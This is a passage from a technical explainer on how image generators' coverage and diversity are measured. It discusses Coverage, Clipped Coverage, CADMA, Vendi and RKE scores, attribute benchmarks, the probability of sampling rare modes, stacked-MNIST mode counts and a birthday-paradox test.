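In larger samples, Coverage falls only because some neighbourhoods in an underweighted mode are empty by chance, and the fall is small. With k = 5, a mode at half its proper weight still has an expected Coverage of 87%, compared with 97% at full weight. Park and Kim point out that Coverage can also be too high when the generated images within a mode are bunched more tightly than the real ones, because each generated image can then lie in the neighbourhoods of many real images at once.

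The recall that Deng and colleagues report for their drifting models is some evidence that these models leave out few kinds of image, but it doesn't show that they produce each kind often enough.

### Counting the images in each neighbourhood

Salvy and colleagues proposed a score called Clipped Coverage. For each real image, it counts the generated images in the ball, divides by k and caps the result at 1:

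raw score = (1/N) Σ_i min(c_i / k, 1)

where c_i is the number of generated images in the ball around real image i. The ball reaches to the kth nearest real neighbour, so a generator with the right weights should put about k images there too. The cap prevents a surplus in one neighbourhood from making up for a shortage in another.

The raw score is hard to interpret because even a perfect generator leaves some balls with too few images by chance. With k = 5 and large samples, a perfect generator's expected raw score is only about 0.75. Salvy and colleagues therefore calculated the expected score for sets that mix images as good as real ones with images so bad that they fall in no ball. They used the result to convert raw scores into equivalent shares of good images. After conversion, a score of 0.4 means that the set covers the target as well as one with 40% good images and 60% useless ones,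 though not necessarily that 60% of the model's own images are useless.

The table applies this to the ten-mode generators from earlier, assuming k = 5, large samples of equal size, and errors only in the mode weights.

| | Overlap with the target | Expected Coverage | Expected Clipped Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Underweighting | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Mode dropping | 90% | 88% | 90% |
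| Mode collapse | 24% | 44% | 24% |

Clipped Coverage stays within about a percentage point of the true overlap in every row, while Coverage is nearly twice the true overlap for the collapsed generator.

A score with a fixed meaning can also show that a model is bad even when there is no other model to compare it with. Salvy and colleagues scored a GAN trained on about 110,000 chest X-rays and found a Clipped Coverage of 0.03.

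On the checks by Räisä and colleagues, however, Clipped Coverage passed only 14 of the 30 criteria, one more than Coverage. Salvy and colleagues dispute four of the failures. In two, the scores were 0.947 and 0.941, and the criterion required 0.95. The other two come from the invention check, and they argue that the score should fall there because the real modes receive fewer images. Even if they are right about all four, Clipped Coverage still fails 12 criteria, including the one that requires the score to stabilize as the sample size grows.

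### Pairing real and generated images

*CADMA* puts a ball around each real image, as Coverage does, but caps the radius at the average for the set so that outliers don't get huge balls. It then pairs each real image with every generated image inside its ball. An algorithm picks as many of these pairs as possible without using any image twice.

In the boxer example, three of the five generated dogs can pair with the three real dogs. The one generated athlete can pair with only one of the three real athletes, which makes four pairs in all. *CADMA* calculates three scores from the pairs, each divided by the number of real images:

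- Capacity-aware coverage is the number of pairs. Here it is 4/6, the same as the true overlap.
- The mode-dropping score counts real images that have a generated image in their ball but no partner. Here it is 2/6, for the two unpaired athletes.
- The mode-collapse score counts generated images that lie in a real image's ball but have no partner. Here it is 2/6, for the two surplus dogs.

These names have unusual meanings here. "Mode dropping" is closer to underweighting, and "mode collapse" means any local surplus, however small. If the generator stopped producing athletes altogether, the mode-dropping score would fall to zero, because no real athlete would have a generated image nearby. The loss would show up only as lower capacity-aware coverage. A low mode-dropping score is therefore a good sign only if capacity-aware coverage is high.

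The scores help explain why RQ-Transformer had high recall but low Coverage in the previous section. On ImageNet, its capacity-aware coverage is 0.41, its mode-dropping score is 0.32 and its mode-collapse score is 0.03. Capacity-aware coverage and the mode-collapse score add up to the share of the model's images that lie in any real image's ball, which is only 44%. The model produces too few images of many kinds, mainly because more than half of its output falls outside these balls, not because it overproduces a few kinds.

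Image quality therefore affects these scores as well as variety. *CADMA* compared the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 at its standard guidance scale of 1.5 and at a scale of 4.0, which pushes images much more strongly to fit their class:

| | Capacity-aware coverage | Mode-dropping score | Mode-collapse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard guidance (1.5) | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.042 |
| Strong guidance (4.0) | 0.826 | 0.035 | 0.145 |

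The stronger guidance raised the share of images inside the real neighbourhoods from 83% to 97%. Most of the extra images were surplus, but enough were paired to raise the coverage score. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that stronger guidance had made the output more varied. Clipped Coverage can mislead in a similar way. For pictures of bedrooms, Salvy and colleagues found that it rose when moderate truncation restricted StyleGAN's input, because regions with many real images became better covered.

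### How accurate are the new scores?

*CADMA* compared nine scores in four tests. Two use artificial data, including a seven-mode set that replaces points from six modes with points from the seventh until the correct coverage is 1/7. The other two use real CIFAR-10 photographs as both the real and the "generated" set. One of these replaces images from nine classes with images from the tenth until the correct coverage is 1/10. In the outlier tests, the replacement images come from outside the target. For five of the nine scores, the table gives the average distance from the correct value.

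| | Artificial, thinned | Artificial, outliers | CIFAR-10, thinned | CIFAR-10, outliers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Probabilistic recall | 0.255 | 0.283 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Capacity-aware coverage | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

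Both new scores are far more accurate than recall and Coverage in these tests. They differ only slightly from each other, and Clipped Coverage is the more accurate of the two in one of the four tests. The researchers who proposed capacity-aware coverage also chose the tests, adapting them from earlier work. The "correct" value in the tests is the overlap in weight, which is almost exactly what their score measures. Recall is defined differently, and should stay high as long as every mode still has some images. The results are good evidence that the new scores detect underweighting, but weaker evidence that one of them is better than the other.

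### What still depends on the setup

All of these scores depend on the feature extractor. Naeem and colleagues showed how much this can matter, using a GAN that generates spectrograms (pictures of sound) of spoken digits. For the same kind of output, Coverage was 0.020 with features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs and 0.653 with features from an untrained network with random weights. The samples included many different digits, so the first score was much too low. Spectrograms are an extreme case because they look nothing like ImageNet photographs, but Salvy and colleagues say the choice of extractor is still an open question for evaluating generators in general.

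Extractors can also distort which images count as neighbours. *GICDM* (2026) reports that common feature spaces contain hubs, which are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points, and that hubs strongly affect distance-based coverage scores. A generated image that acts as a hub can make many real images count as covered. Pairing limits this effect because each generated image can be matched to only one real image.

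Coverage scores also depend on the neighbourhood size, k. *CADMA* uses k = 70 for its main tests because smaller values gave low scores even when the two sets of CIFAR-10 photographs had the same mix of classes. Results were stable for k between about 40 and 80. Its comparisons of ImageNet models use k = 20, outside that range, so those scores are better for comparing the models with one another than for judging any one alone. In a test on one set of generated faces, Salvy and colleagues found that Clipped Coverage was relatively stable as k changed.

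Larger neighbourhoods can hide repetition, because neither new score measures whether the generated images within a neighbourhood differ from one another. With k = 70, many copies of the same picture could each pair with a different real image nearby. A generator could therefore produce every broad kind of image in the right proportion and score well, while repeating itself within each kind.

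## How is diversity measured for a single prompt?

Recall and Coverage compare generated images with a set of real ones, which rarely exists for a single prompt. A collection of captioned photographs may have only a few with captions like "A famous boxer", too few to show how often each meaning, dog or athlete, should appear. Someone could build a reference set by hand, but would first have to decide how many dogs and how many athletes to include. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) points out that each new category would need another such set, which makes the approach expensive and hard to adapt.

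Researchers therefore usually measure diversity instead, by generating several images from one prompt and calculating how much they differ. This needs no target distribution, which makes it convenient but limits what it can show.

### Average similarity between pairs

A similarity function k gives each pair of images a number, usually 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two images' feature vectors. For n images, the average over all pairs is

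average similarity = (2/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} k(x_i, x_j)

A lower average cosine similarity means a more diverse set. Some researchers report the average distance instead. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) uses 40 images for each of 25 prompts and averages the squared distance between their CLIP vectors. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures rank sets of images in the same order of diversity.

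The average similarity between pairs of images can hide repetition. Suppose a set contains the same picture of a dog twice and the same picture of an athlete twice. The two pairs of identical pictures each have a similarity of 1. If the other four pairs, each a dog and an athlete, have a similarity of 0, the average is 1/3. Four different pictures would have the same average if every pair had a similarity of 1/3.

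*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) gives a real example of average similarity missing duplicates, among models that generate molecules. One model ranked among the most diverse by average similarity because most of its molecules had little in common. But it had also produced many exact duplicates, and the Vendi Score ranked it as the least diverse.

### The Vendi score and RKE

The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. The calculation starts with a table K of all the similarities, with n rows and n columns, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n of this table are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated like probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

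Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

When the images fall into groups of identical pictures and the groups have nothing in common, each group has one eigenvalue equal to its share of the set, and the remaining eigenvalues are zero. Two pairs of identical images have eigenvalues of 1/2 and 1/2, so the entropy is log 2 and the Vendi score is 2. Three identical images of a dog and one of an athlete have eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is about 0.56 and the Vendi score is about 1.75. The second score is lower because the split is uneven.

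RKE, short for Rényi Kernel Entropy, uses the same eigenvalues but squares them:

RKE = 1/Σ λ_i²

The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average squared similarity over all n² entries of the table, so RKE can be calculated without finding the eigenvalues. With three dogs and one athlete, 10 of the 16 entries are 1 and the others are 0, so RKE is 16/10, or 1.6. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) places such scores in one family, with Vendi at order 1 and a counterpart of RKE at order 2. Higher orders give more weight to the common kinds, so RKE is lower than Vendi when the split is uneven.

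| Four images | Average similarity | Vendi | RKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 1/2 | 1.75 | 1.6 |
| Two identical pairs | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Every pair has similarity 1/3 | 1/3 | 3.46 | 3 |
| All unrelated | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both scores distinguish the two sets that have the same average similarity. Many researchers report an average and a Vendi score together, as *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) does for each prompt.

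The best evidence for preferring Vendi and RKE to average distance comes from text. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items, using both simulated points and sentences from Wikipedia. They separately varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how different the categories were from one another. Vendi and RKE followed all three more reliably than average distance. But no measure responded to only one of the three, so a higher score cannot show whether a set has more categories, a more even spread or bigger differences between categories. The results may not fully apply to images, or to sets of four.

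Images pooled from many prompts vary partly because the prompts differ. To remove this variety, Jalali and colleagues split the entropy into I(X;T), the part that depends on the prompts, and H(X|T), the part that remains once the prompt is known.

### Why larger sets score higher

A small set usually understates a generator's diversity. Take a generator that can draw only two pictures for "A famous boxer", one of a dog and one of an athlete, each half the time. Its Vendi score over unlimited draws is 2. A set of four contains two of each with probability 3/8, three of one with probability 1/2 and only one picture with probability 1/8. The average score is therefore

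(3/8 × 2) + (1/2 × 1.75) + (1/8 × 1) ≈ 1.75

More generally, Farnia and colleagues proved that for independent draws from any distribution, the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. They also measured the score on three sets of real photographs (ImageNet, faces and everyday scenes). In all three, it was still rising markedly at 20,000 images, about the largest sample for which they could calculate it exactly.

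Two Vendi scores are therefore comparable only if they come from sets of the same size. When Farnia and colleagues matched the sizes, the generated images still scored lower than the real ones in all three datasets, so sample size alone does not explain the gap.

Part of the bias in RKE comes from comparing each image with itself. These comparisons always give a similarity of 1, and they make up a quarter of all comparisons in a set of four images but only 1% in a set of 100. Leaving them out gives an unbiased estimate of the average squared similarity. The Vendi score has no such simple correction.

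Dividing a Vendi score by the size of the set does not make it comparable across sets of different sizes. *T-DIG* converts the Vendi score for K images to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula (Vendi − 1)/(K − 1). A generator that produces only two different pictures would get about 0.25 for sets of four, but only about 0.01 for sets of 100, where its Vendi score is nearly 2 out of a possible 100.

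### Why a diverse set can still miss modes

Four unrelated smeared images get the highest possible Vendi score for a set of four. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that random noise can score highly and recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality.

More diversity does not always mean better coverage, even among good images. The table below includes the ten-mode generators from earlier sections, whose target has six common modes and four rare ones, plus a generator that draws all ten modes equally often and another that draws ten kinds of artefact. Its values apply when images within a mode are identical, different modes have nothing in common, and the samples are very large.

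| | Vendi | RKE | Overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 8.0 | 7.3 | 100% |
| Underweighting | 6.3 | 6.1 | 91% |
| Mode dropping | 6.0 | 6.0 | 90% |
| Mode collapse | 1.6 | 1.2 | 24% |
| All ten modes equally often | 10 | 10 | 70% |
| Ten kinds of artefact | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Both scores easily detect the collapsed generator, but they also rank the two generators in the last rows above the perfect copy. Drawing all ten modes equally often would be right if an even balance were the chosen target, but neither score uses a target.

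Measures of diversity and coverage can rank models in opposite orders. Friedman and Dieng compared generators trained on cat photographs and found that the diffusion model ADM had a higher recall than the GAN StyleGAN2 (0.52 against 0.43) but a lower Vendi score (13.1 against 13.6). They suggest that ADM may cover more kinds of real image while producing many near-duplicates.

A Vendi score also doesn't show which modes are missing. A set with a boxer dog and an athlete can score 2, but so can a set with two very different dogs. The set with the dog and the athlete could even score lower if the score uses CLIP, which may place the two kinds of boxer close together.

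### Asking people about one attribute

People also disagree about diversity when they aren't told what should vary. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, a study led by Google DeepMind. Their pilot used ten pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as flowers and their colour. Raters saw two sets of images side by side and judged which was more diverse, or answered that they were equally diverse or that they couldn't tell. For example, one set might show roses in eight colours, and the other eight kinds of flower, all red. An answer counted as correct if it was right about the chosen attribute.

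| | Sets of four | Sets of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute not named | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Attribute named | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Attribute named, and raters count its values | not reported | 77.9% |

The 30% result is close to chance, but it does not show that people are bad at seeing diversity, because a rater who thought eight kinds of flower were more diverse than eight colours of rose had a reasonable answer to the question as asked. The fall from 82.5% to 53.3% is more worrying, because the raters knew which attribute to judge and still struggled with eight images. Asking them to count the different colours first recovered most of the loss.

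The main study used this counting method on 86 concept-attribute pairs, such as apples and colour or chairs and style. A language model proposed the pairs, and the researchers removed those that would be hard to judge. They generated 20 images per prompt with each of five models (Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5, Muse 2.2, DALL·E 3 and Flux 1.1). They then combined the images at random into sets of eight and had five raters judge each comparison. The main study and the pilots together produced 24,591 annotations.

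The raters agreed closely with one another. They rated Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 best, and no other model was significantly more diverse than either. Muse 2.2 and the two Imagen models had identical average scores on a test of whether images match their prompts, so the differences in diversity between these three are unlikely to arise because one of them produced images that match their prompts less well.

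Albuquerque and colleagues then checked how often the set with the higher Vendi score was also the one that people had called more diverse, leaving out pairs that people considered equal. The two agreed in about 65% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to about 80% when the raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four, as they did in about 24% of the data. Vendi is therefore fairly good at finding large differences, such as between a set of near-identical pictures and a varied one, but unreliable for ranking models with similar diversity.

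One problem is that the standard calculation does not account for which attribute matters. The researchers tried to specify the attribute by using networks that process an image together with a question. Questions about the attribute gave no consistent advantage over the unrelated question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", which suggests that these networks largely ignored the text. The researchers had more promising results when they showed both sets to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, and asked it to count. On the pilot sets, it was more accurate than the human raters.

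### Similarity with respect to a named aspect

In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) trained a measure that compares images on a specified aspect, such as lighting or pose. They collected about a million human judgements by showing people three images, naming an aspect and asking which image was the odd one out. Two people shown the same images and aspect agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. The table shows how often each automatic method agreed with a randomly chosen person.

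| | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| LPIPS, which ignores the aspect | 46.2% |
| DreamSim, which ignores the aspect | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told the aspect | 58.4% |
| The new measure, TPIPS | 64.7% |

TPIPS agrees with human judgments nearly as well as people agree with each other, at least on images like those it was trained on. It does not separate aspects of an image perfectly. Even when set to compare only the number of objects, it rated two ducks as more similar to two other ducks than to two objects of another kind.

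*T-DIG* calculates the Vendi score from TPIPS similarities, so the score measures variety in one chosen respect. Its test prompts came from people who looked at a set of images and wrote down what they wanted to vary, and their wishes differed a great deal. For a prompt about people at a table with laptops and books, one person wanted different camera angles and laptops, another wanted different activities, and a third wanted different ethnicities.

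On the scale from 0 to 1, independent draws scored 0.124 for Qwen-Image, 0.202 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.211 for the Medium version. If the sets held four images, as they did in *T-DIG*'s training, these scores correspond to 1.4 to 1.6 effectively different images. The small-sample bias described above accounts for part of the shortfall from four.

The same tests show why a diversity score needs a check that the images still fit the prompt. A method called CADS, which adds noise to the numerical form of the prompt, more than doubled Qwen-Image's diversity score, to 0.293. But the score for how well the images matched the prompt fell from 0.889 to 0.808, so some of the added variety may have come from images that fit the prompt less well.

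### Listing what should appear

A list of expected attributes makes it possible to name what is missing. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, built such a test, DivBench, for the gender and race of people in generated images. It has 60 prompts. Twenty, such as "farmer", leave both attributes open. Another 20 fix the gender, such as "pope", and 20 fix the race, such as "Maasai person". For each prompt the researchers generated 100 images and had a vision-language model label them. They then calculated

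attribute precision = correct labels / labels that appeared

attribute recall = correct labels / labels that should appear

If every generated farmer is a man, the gender precision is 1/1 and the recall is 1/2, because women are missing. If the generated popes include both men and women, the recall is 1/1 but the precision is 1/2. Low recall means too little diversity, and low precision means too much. Excess diversity became a well-known problem in February 2024, when Google suspended image generation in Gemini after it produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers.

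Nearly all of the nine models had high precision, but their recall varied widely. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall but lower precision than the others. Stable Diffusion, Flux, Imagen and DALL·E left out many of the expected attributes. Stable Diffusion 3.5's precision and recall both improved when a language model added suitable attributes to the prompts.

Both scores count the distinct labels that appear, not how often each appears, so a single image can change them. A model that draws one farmer in 100 as a woman would get full gender recall on about 63% of sets of 100 images, but on only about 4% of sets of four. The larger sets would therefore often hide that the model severely underrepresents women. One gender-labelling error among 100 images of popes would likewise halve the gender precision. The benchmark also reduces gender to two categories and race to four, a simplification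 that Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a model draws by default and on request

A model that always draws men for "farmer" may still draw a woman when the prompt asks for one. Teotia and colleagues separately measure whether a model varies an attribute when the prompt leaves it open and whether it produces the attribute when the prompt specifies it. Their benchmark covers 30 everyday concepts, such as tables and birds, and 494 attributes. A general prompt might be "A table in a living room", and a specific one might be "A glass table in a living room".

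For each image i and attribute a, a vision-language model estimates the probability s(i, a) that the image shows the attribute. The score S(p, a) for a prompt p is the average of s(i, a) over the images, minus the average for the other attributes of the same type. The two summary scores are

Does-It = 1 − average of |S(p, a)| over the general prompts

Can-It = average of S(p, a) over the specific prompts, where a is the requested attribute

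Suppose the possible materials are wood, glass and metal, and the estimates are always 0 or 1. If the general prompt produces only wooden tables, S is 1 for wood and −0.5 for both glass and metal. The average absolute value of S is 2/3, so Does-It is 1/3. If the prompt produces an even mix of materials, every S is 0 and Does-It is 1. If every request for a glass table produces one, Can-It for glass is 1.

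Images that show none of the materials would also make every S zero and produce a perfect Does-It score, so artefacts can make this measure misleading too. But their Can-It score would be 0, which is a good reason to report both.

| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
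| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues see a trade-off in which larger models follow requests better but vary less by default. Does-It scores fall steadily but only slightly as model size increases. Can-It scores rise with size, except that the largest model scores below the second largest. Comparing four models that also differ in design and training data cannot isolate the effect of size.

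The results for single attributes are more informative. When the prompt only mentioned an airplane, all four models drew mostly passenger planes and few or no military ones, but some of the models drew military planes well when asked to. Conversely, LDM3.5L drew birds with closed wings by default but struggled to draw them when the prompt specified closed wings.

Low default diversity may reflect the training data. Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Flow-Int on a known set of captioned images and scored those images in the same way as the generated ones. The two sets of attribute scores had a correlation of 0.85, so for most attributes the model's output matched its training data, even where the output was not evenly balanced. Flying birds were an exception, because they were fairly common in the training images but rare in the output.

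A high Can-It score does not prove that a mode has any probability under the original prompt. Adding "military" changes the distribution of images, so a model could draw military planes perfectly when asked for them and still never draw one for "An airplane". The benchmark also does not separate different meanings of the same word. If the attributes for "boxer" were written with the dog in mind, they would cover coat colour and pose, and a model could do well on all of them without ever drawing an athlete.

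## How many independent draws does it take to see every mode?

The simplest way to find out whether a model ever draws an athlete for "A famous boxer" is to keep running the prompt with new seeds. If athletes have weight w, each draw misses them with probability 1 − w. Independent draws don't affect one another, so these probabilities multiply, and the chance that K draws contain no athlete is

(1 − w)^K

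A mode with a weight of 2% is missing from 0.98⁴, or 92%, of batches of four independent images. *Particle Guidance* (Corso, Xu and colleagues, 2023) noted that the most widely used text-to-image models generally limited users to four images per prompt.

The same formula gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing the mode. Solving (1 − w)^K = 0.05 for K gives log 0.05 / log(1 − w), rounded up.

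| Weight of the mode | Missing from 4 draws | Missing from 100 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | practically never | 5 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 81% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 92% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 96% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 90% | 2,995 |

For rare modes, the last column is close to 3/w, so halving the weight doubles the number of draws. The number needed also varies widely between runs. A mode with 2% weight first appears on the 50th draw on average, but in 36% of runs it still hasn't appeared after 50 draws.

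### Absent or just rare?

Suppose 100 draws contain no athlete. If athletes had a weight of 3%, this would happen only 4.8% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the result rules out any weight above 2.95%, but the weight could still be 1% or 2% rather than zero.

If a mode does not appear in K independent draws, its weight could still be as high as about 3/K, at 95% confidence. For a thousand draws, this limit is 0.3%. The limit shrinks with more draws but never reaches zero, so no number of independent draws can distinguish a mode that the model has dropped from one that it draws extremely rarely. For four draws, the exact limit is 53%, so drawing four dogs gives little evidence about whether the model also produces athletes.

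Morshed and Boddeti found only one meaning of "boxer" in 100 draws from Stable Diffusion 3, but the other could still have a weight of nearly 3%. Their comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which showed both meanings, is even weaker evidence for any single prompt. If both models gave the less common meaning a weight of 1%, it would appear in only one of the two sets of 100 draws 46% of the time.

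Seeing a mode once proves that it is present but gives a poor estimate of its weight. A mode that appears once in 100 draws could plausibly have any weight from 0.03% to 5.4%.

The difference between a rare mode and an absent one matters most to someone trying to fix the problem. A better sampling method might bring out a rare mode, but a mode the model never learned may require more training.

### Collecting all the modes

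Each mode m appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − w_m)^K. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of modes in K draws:

expected modes seen = Σ_m [1 − (1 − w_m)^K]

With ten equally likely modes, the average number found in ten independent draws is 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5. Corso and colleagues checked this with ten identical bell curves spaced evenly around a circle. They used the exact equations for the target instead of a trained network, so the draws could miss a mode only by chance. The draws found about 6.5 modes on average, as predicted.

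Seeing all ten takes 29.3 draws on average. The first draw always finds a new mode. The next draw has a 9/10 chance of finding another, so the second mode takes 10/9 draws on average, the third takes 10/8, and so on up to the last mode, which takes ten. Adding these up gives

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3

If a model produces ten modes with equal probability, seeing all of them takes an average of 29.3 independent draws, 18.3 of which are spent finding the last three. Planning around the average is risky, because 29 draws find all ten modes only 59% of the time. A 95% chance takes 51 draws.

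Corso and colleagues point out that independent draws are most wasteful when there are about as many draws as modes. With 1,000 equally likely modes, 1,000 draws find only about 632 of them on average. Four draws nearly always land in four different modes, and 10,000 draws nearly always find every mode.

Equal weights are the best case, because unequal weights always lower the expected number of modes found. In another test, Corso and colleagues used seven modes, one weighted 40% and the other six 10% each. Ten independent draws covered 4.9 modes on average, which matches the formula. Seven equal modes would have given 5.5. When weights are very unequal, a handful of draws from a distribution with thousands of modes can keep landing in the same one.

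### Ten unequal modes

Morshed and Boddeti ran a similar experiment on trained networks, using their toy problem with six common and four rare modes. They trained the same small network with four versions of flow matching, then drew 1,000 sets of each size from two to ten points for each version. Ten independent draws from the version called mini-batch optimal transport covered 5.64 modes on average. No set from any of the four versions included all ten modes.

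They say that 5.64 is to be expected, since six of the modes are common. That is roughly right, but a typical set of ten draws misses a common mode and includes a rare one. With the weights from the earlier example, ten draws from even a perfect copy of the target show only 5.7 modes on average, of which about 4.8 are common and 0.9 are rare.

The absence of a full set is even less informative, because ten draws can show all ten modes only if each mode appears exactly once. With ten equal modes, this happens in 0.036% of sets, so 1,000 sets would include no full one about 70% of the time. With the example's unequal weights, it happens about once in 62,000 sets, so even a network that had learned the target perfectly would almost certainly have produced no full set. The experiment shows how inefficient independent sampling is, but not that the networks had left any mode unlearned.

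### How a large sample hides collapse

Drawing more images fixes this problem but can hide how unevenly a generator covers the modes. The table shows how many modes two generators are expected to produce. One draws ten modes equally often, and the other puts 91% of its images in one mode and 1% in each of the other nine.

| Draws | Even generator | Skewed generator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
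| 10 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In ten draws, the skewed generator looks as narrow as it is. In 1,000 draws, all ten modes appear 99.96% of the time, so counting modes gives both generators a perfect score. But the two distributions share only 19% of their probability mass, 10% on the dominant mode and 1% on each of the other nine, so their total variation distance is 0.81.

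The share of images in each mode reveals the collapse in the large sample, but counting modes discards this information. In 1,000 images from the skewed generator, about 910 show the dominant mode and about ten show each of the others. Even ten images can be enough, because the skewed generator puts all ten in one mode 39% of the time, while the even generator does so about once in a billion sets. Neighbourhood scores that only check whether an image is present have the same weakness as mode counts.

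### Counting to 1,000

Researchers have long tested GANs by counting modes on a dataset called stacked MNIST. Lin and colleagues' version has 128,000 images, each combining three random handwritten digits as its red, green and blue layers. Three digits make 1,000 possible combinations, and each combination is a mode. A classifier identifies the digits in each generated image to determine its mode.

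*VEEGAN* (2017), which proposed a GAN designed to reduce mode collapse, used 26,000 images from each model for this test. *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) counts a mode if the classifier assigns at least one image to it. A generator that produces all 1,000 modes equally often needs about 7,500 draws on average to show every mode, so 26,000 is plenty. But a sample that large can hide big imbalances, because a mode with only a tenth of its proper weight still appears 93% of the time. A single misclassified image can also add a mode that the generator never produced.

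*Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) used a stricter rule for some of its artificial data. It counted a mode as covered only if the mode received at least 1% of the images it would get if all modes were equally likely. This rule is still lenient, because the skewed generator's rare modes get 10% of an equal share and pass easily. With 26,000 images and 1,000 modes, the rule would require 0.26 of an image, which in practice means one.

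Many papers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the mode shares are from the target's. If q_m is the share of generated images in mode m and the N modes should be equal, it is

KL = Σ_m q_m log(N q_m)

A perfectly even generator has a KL divergence of 0. With natural logarithms, N × exp(−KL) gives the effective number of modes. This equals the Vendi score if images from different modes have nothing in common and images within a mode are identical. The skewed ten-mode generator has a KL divergence of 1.80, which gives 1.6 effective modes.

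*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for eleven models, including the paper's own, R3GAN. Six of them have a perfect count of 1,000. The table shows five of the eleven models, with the KL divergence converted into effective modes.

| Model | Modes found | KL divergence | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 | 657 |
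| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 | 756 |
| Adv. DSM | 1,000 | 1.49 | 225 |
| PresGAN | 1,000 | 0.12 | 887 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 | 971 |

Adv. DSM produces every mode but spreads its samples far less evenly than StyleGAN2, which misses 60 modes. Ranking the two by mode count alone would put them in the wrong order for most purposes. R3GAN's result is close to the best the test can measure. Even a perfectly even generator would have a KL divergence of about 0.019 in a sample of 26,000, because chance makes some modes more common than others.

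### Pooling many prompts

A large sample can also hide collapse if its images come from many prompts. Suppose ten prompts each name a different animal, and the images can be in any of ten styles. For "a fox", 91% of the images are watercolours and each other style gets 1%. For "an owl", 91% are pencil drawings, and each remaining animal has a different dominant style in the same proportion. If every prompt contributes the same number of images, each style makes up 10% of the whole sample, even though the images for each prompt are nearly all in one style.

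Every prompt has the same skewed distribution as before, but each favors a different style. If someone generates the same number of images for each prompt and pools them, every style gets (91% + 9 × 1%)/10, which is exactly 10%. Checking the shares exposed the earlier skewed generator, but it can't expose this one once the images are pooled. No measure of the pooled styles can detect the problem, however large the sample, so the images have to stay grouped by prompt.

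When Jalali and colleagues separate the variety due to the prompts from the rest, the Vendi score splits into two factors:

Vendi = Conditional-Vendi × Information-Vendi

Conditional-Vendi measures the variety that remains once the prompt is known. If pictures are compared only by style, the pooled Vendi score in the example is 10 and Conditional-Vendi is 1.65. The remaining factor of 6.06 comes from the prompts.

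Conditional-Vendi needs either several images per prompt or images from similar prompts to compare. If the prompts have nothing in common and each has a single image, the score is 1 for every generator, because the data don't show what else the generator could have produced for a prompt.

Conditional-Vendi can also require a very large sample, because it uses every combination of an image feature and a prompt feature. With 512 of each, there are about 260,000 combinations. Jalali and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only the largest eigenvalues, usually 1,000 to 10,000.

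### Estimating variety from duplicates

Counting modes or measuring their shares requires a list of modes, and no such list exists for most photographs. Another way to estimate variety is to look for repeated images, because a generator that can produce only a few different images will soon produce the same one twice.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, based a test on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. If a generator can make N different images and all are equally likely, the chance that s draws are all different is approximately

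exp(−s(s − 1)/(2N))

This falls to one half when s is about 1.18√N, so a fairly small batch can reveal the limits of a much larger collection.

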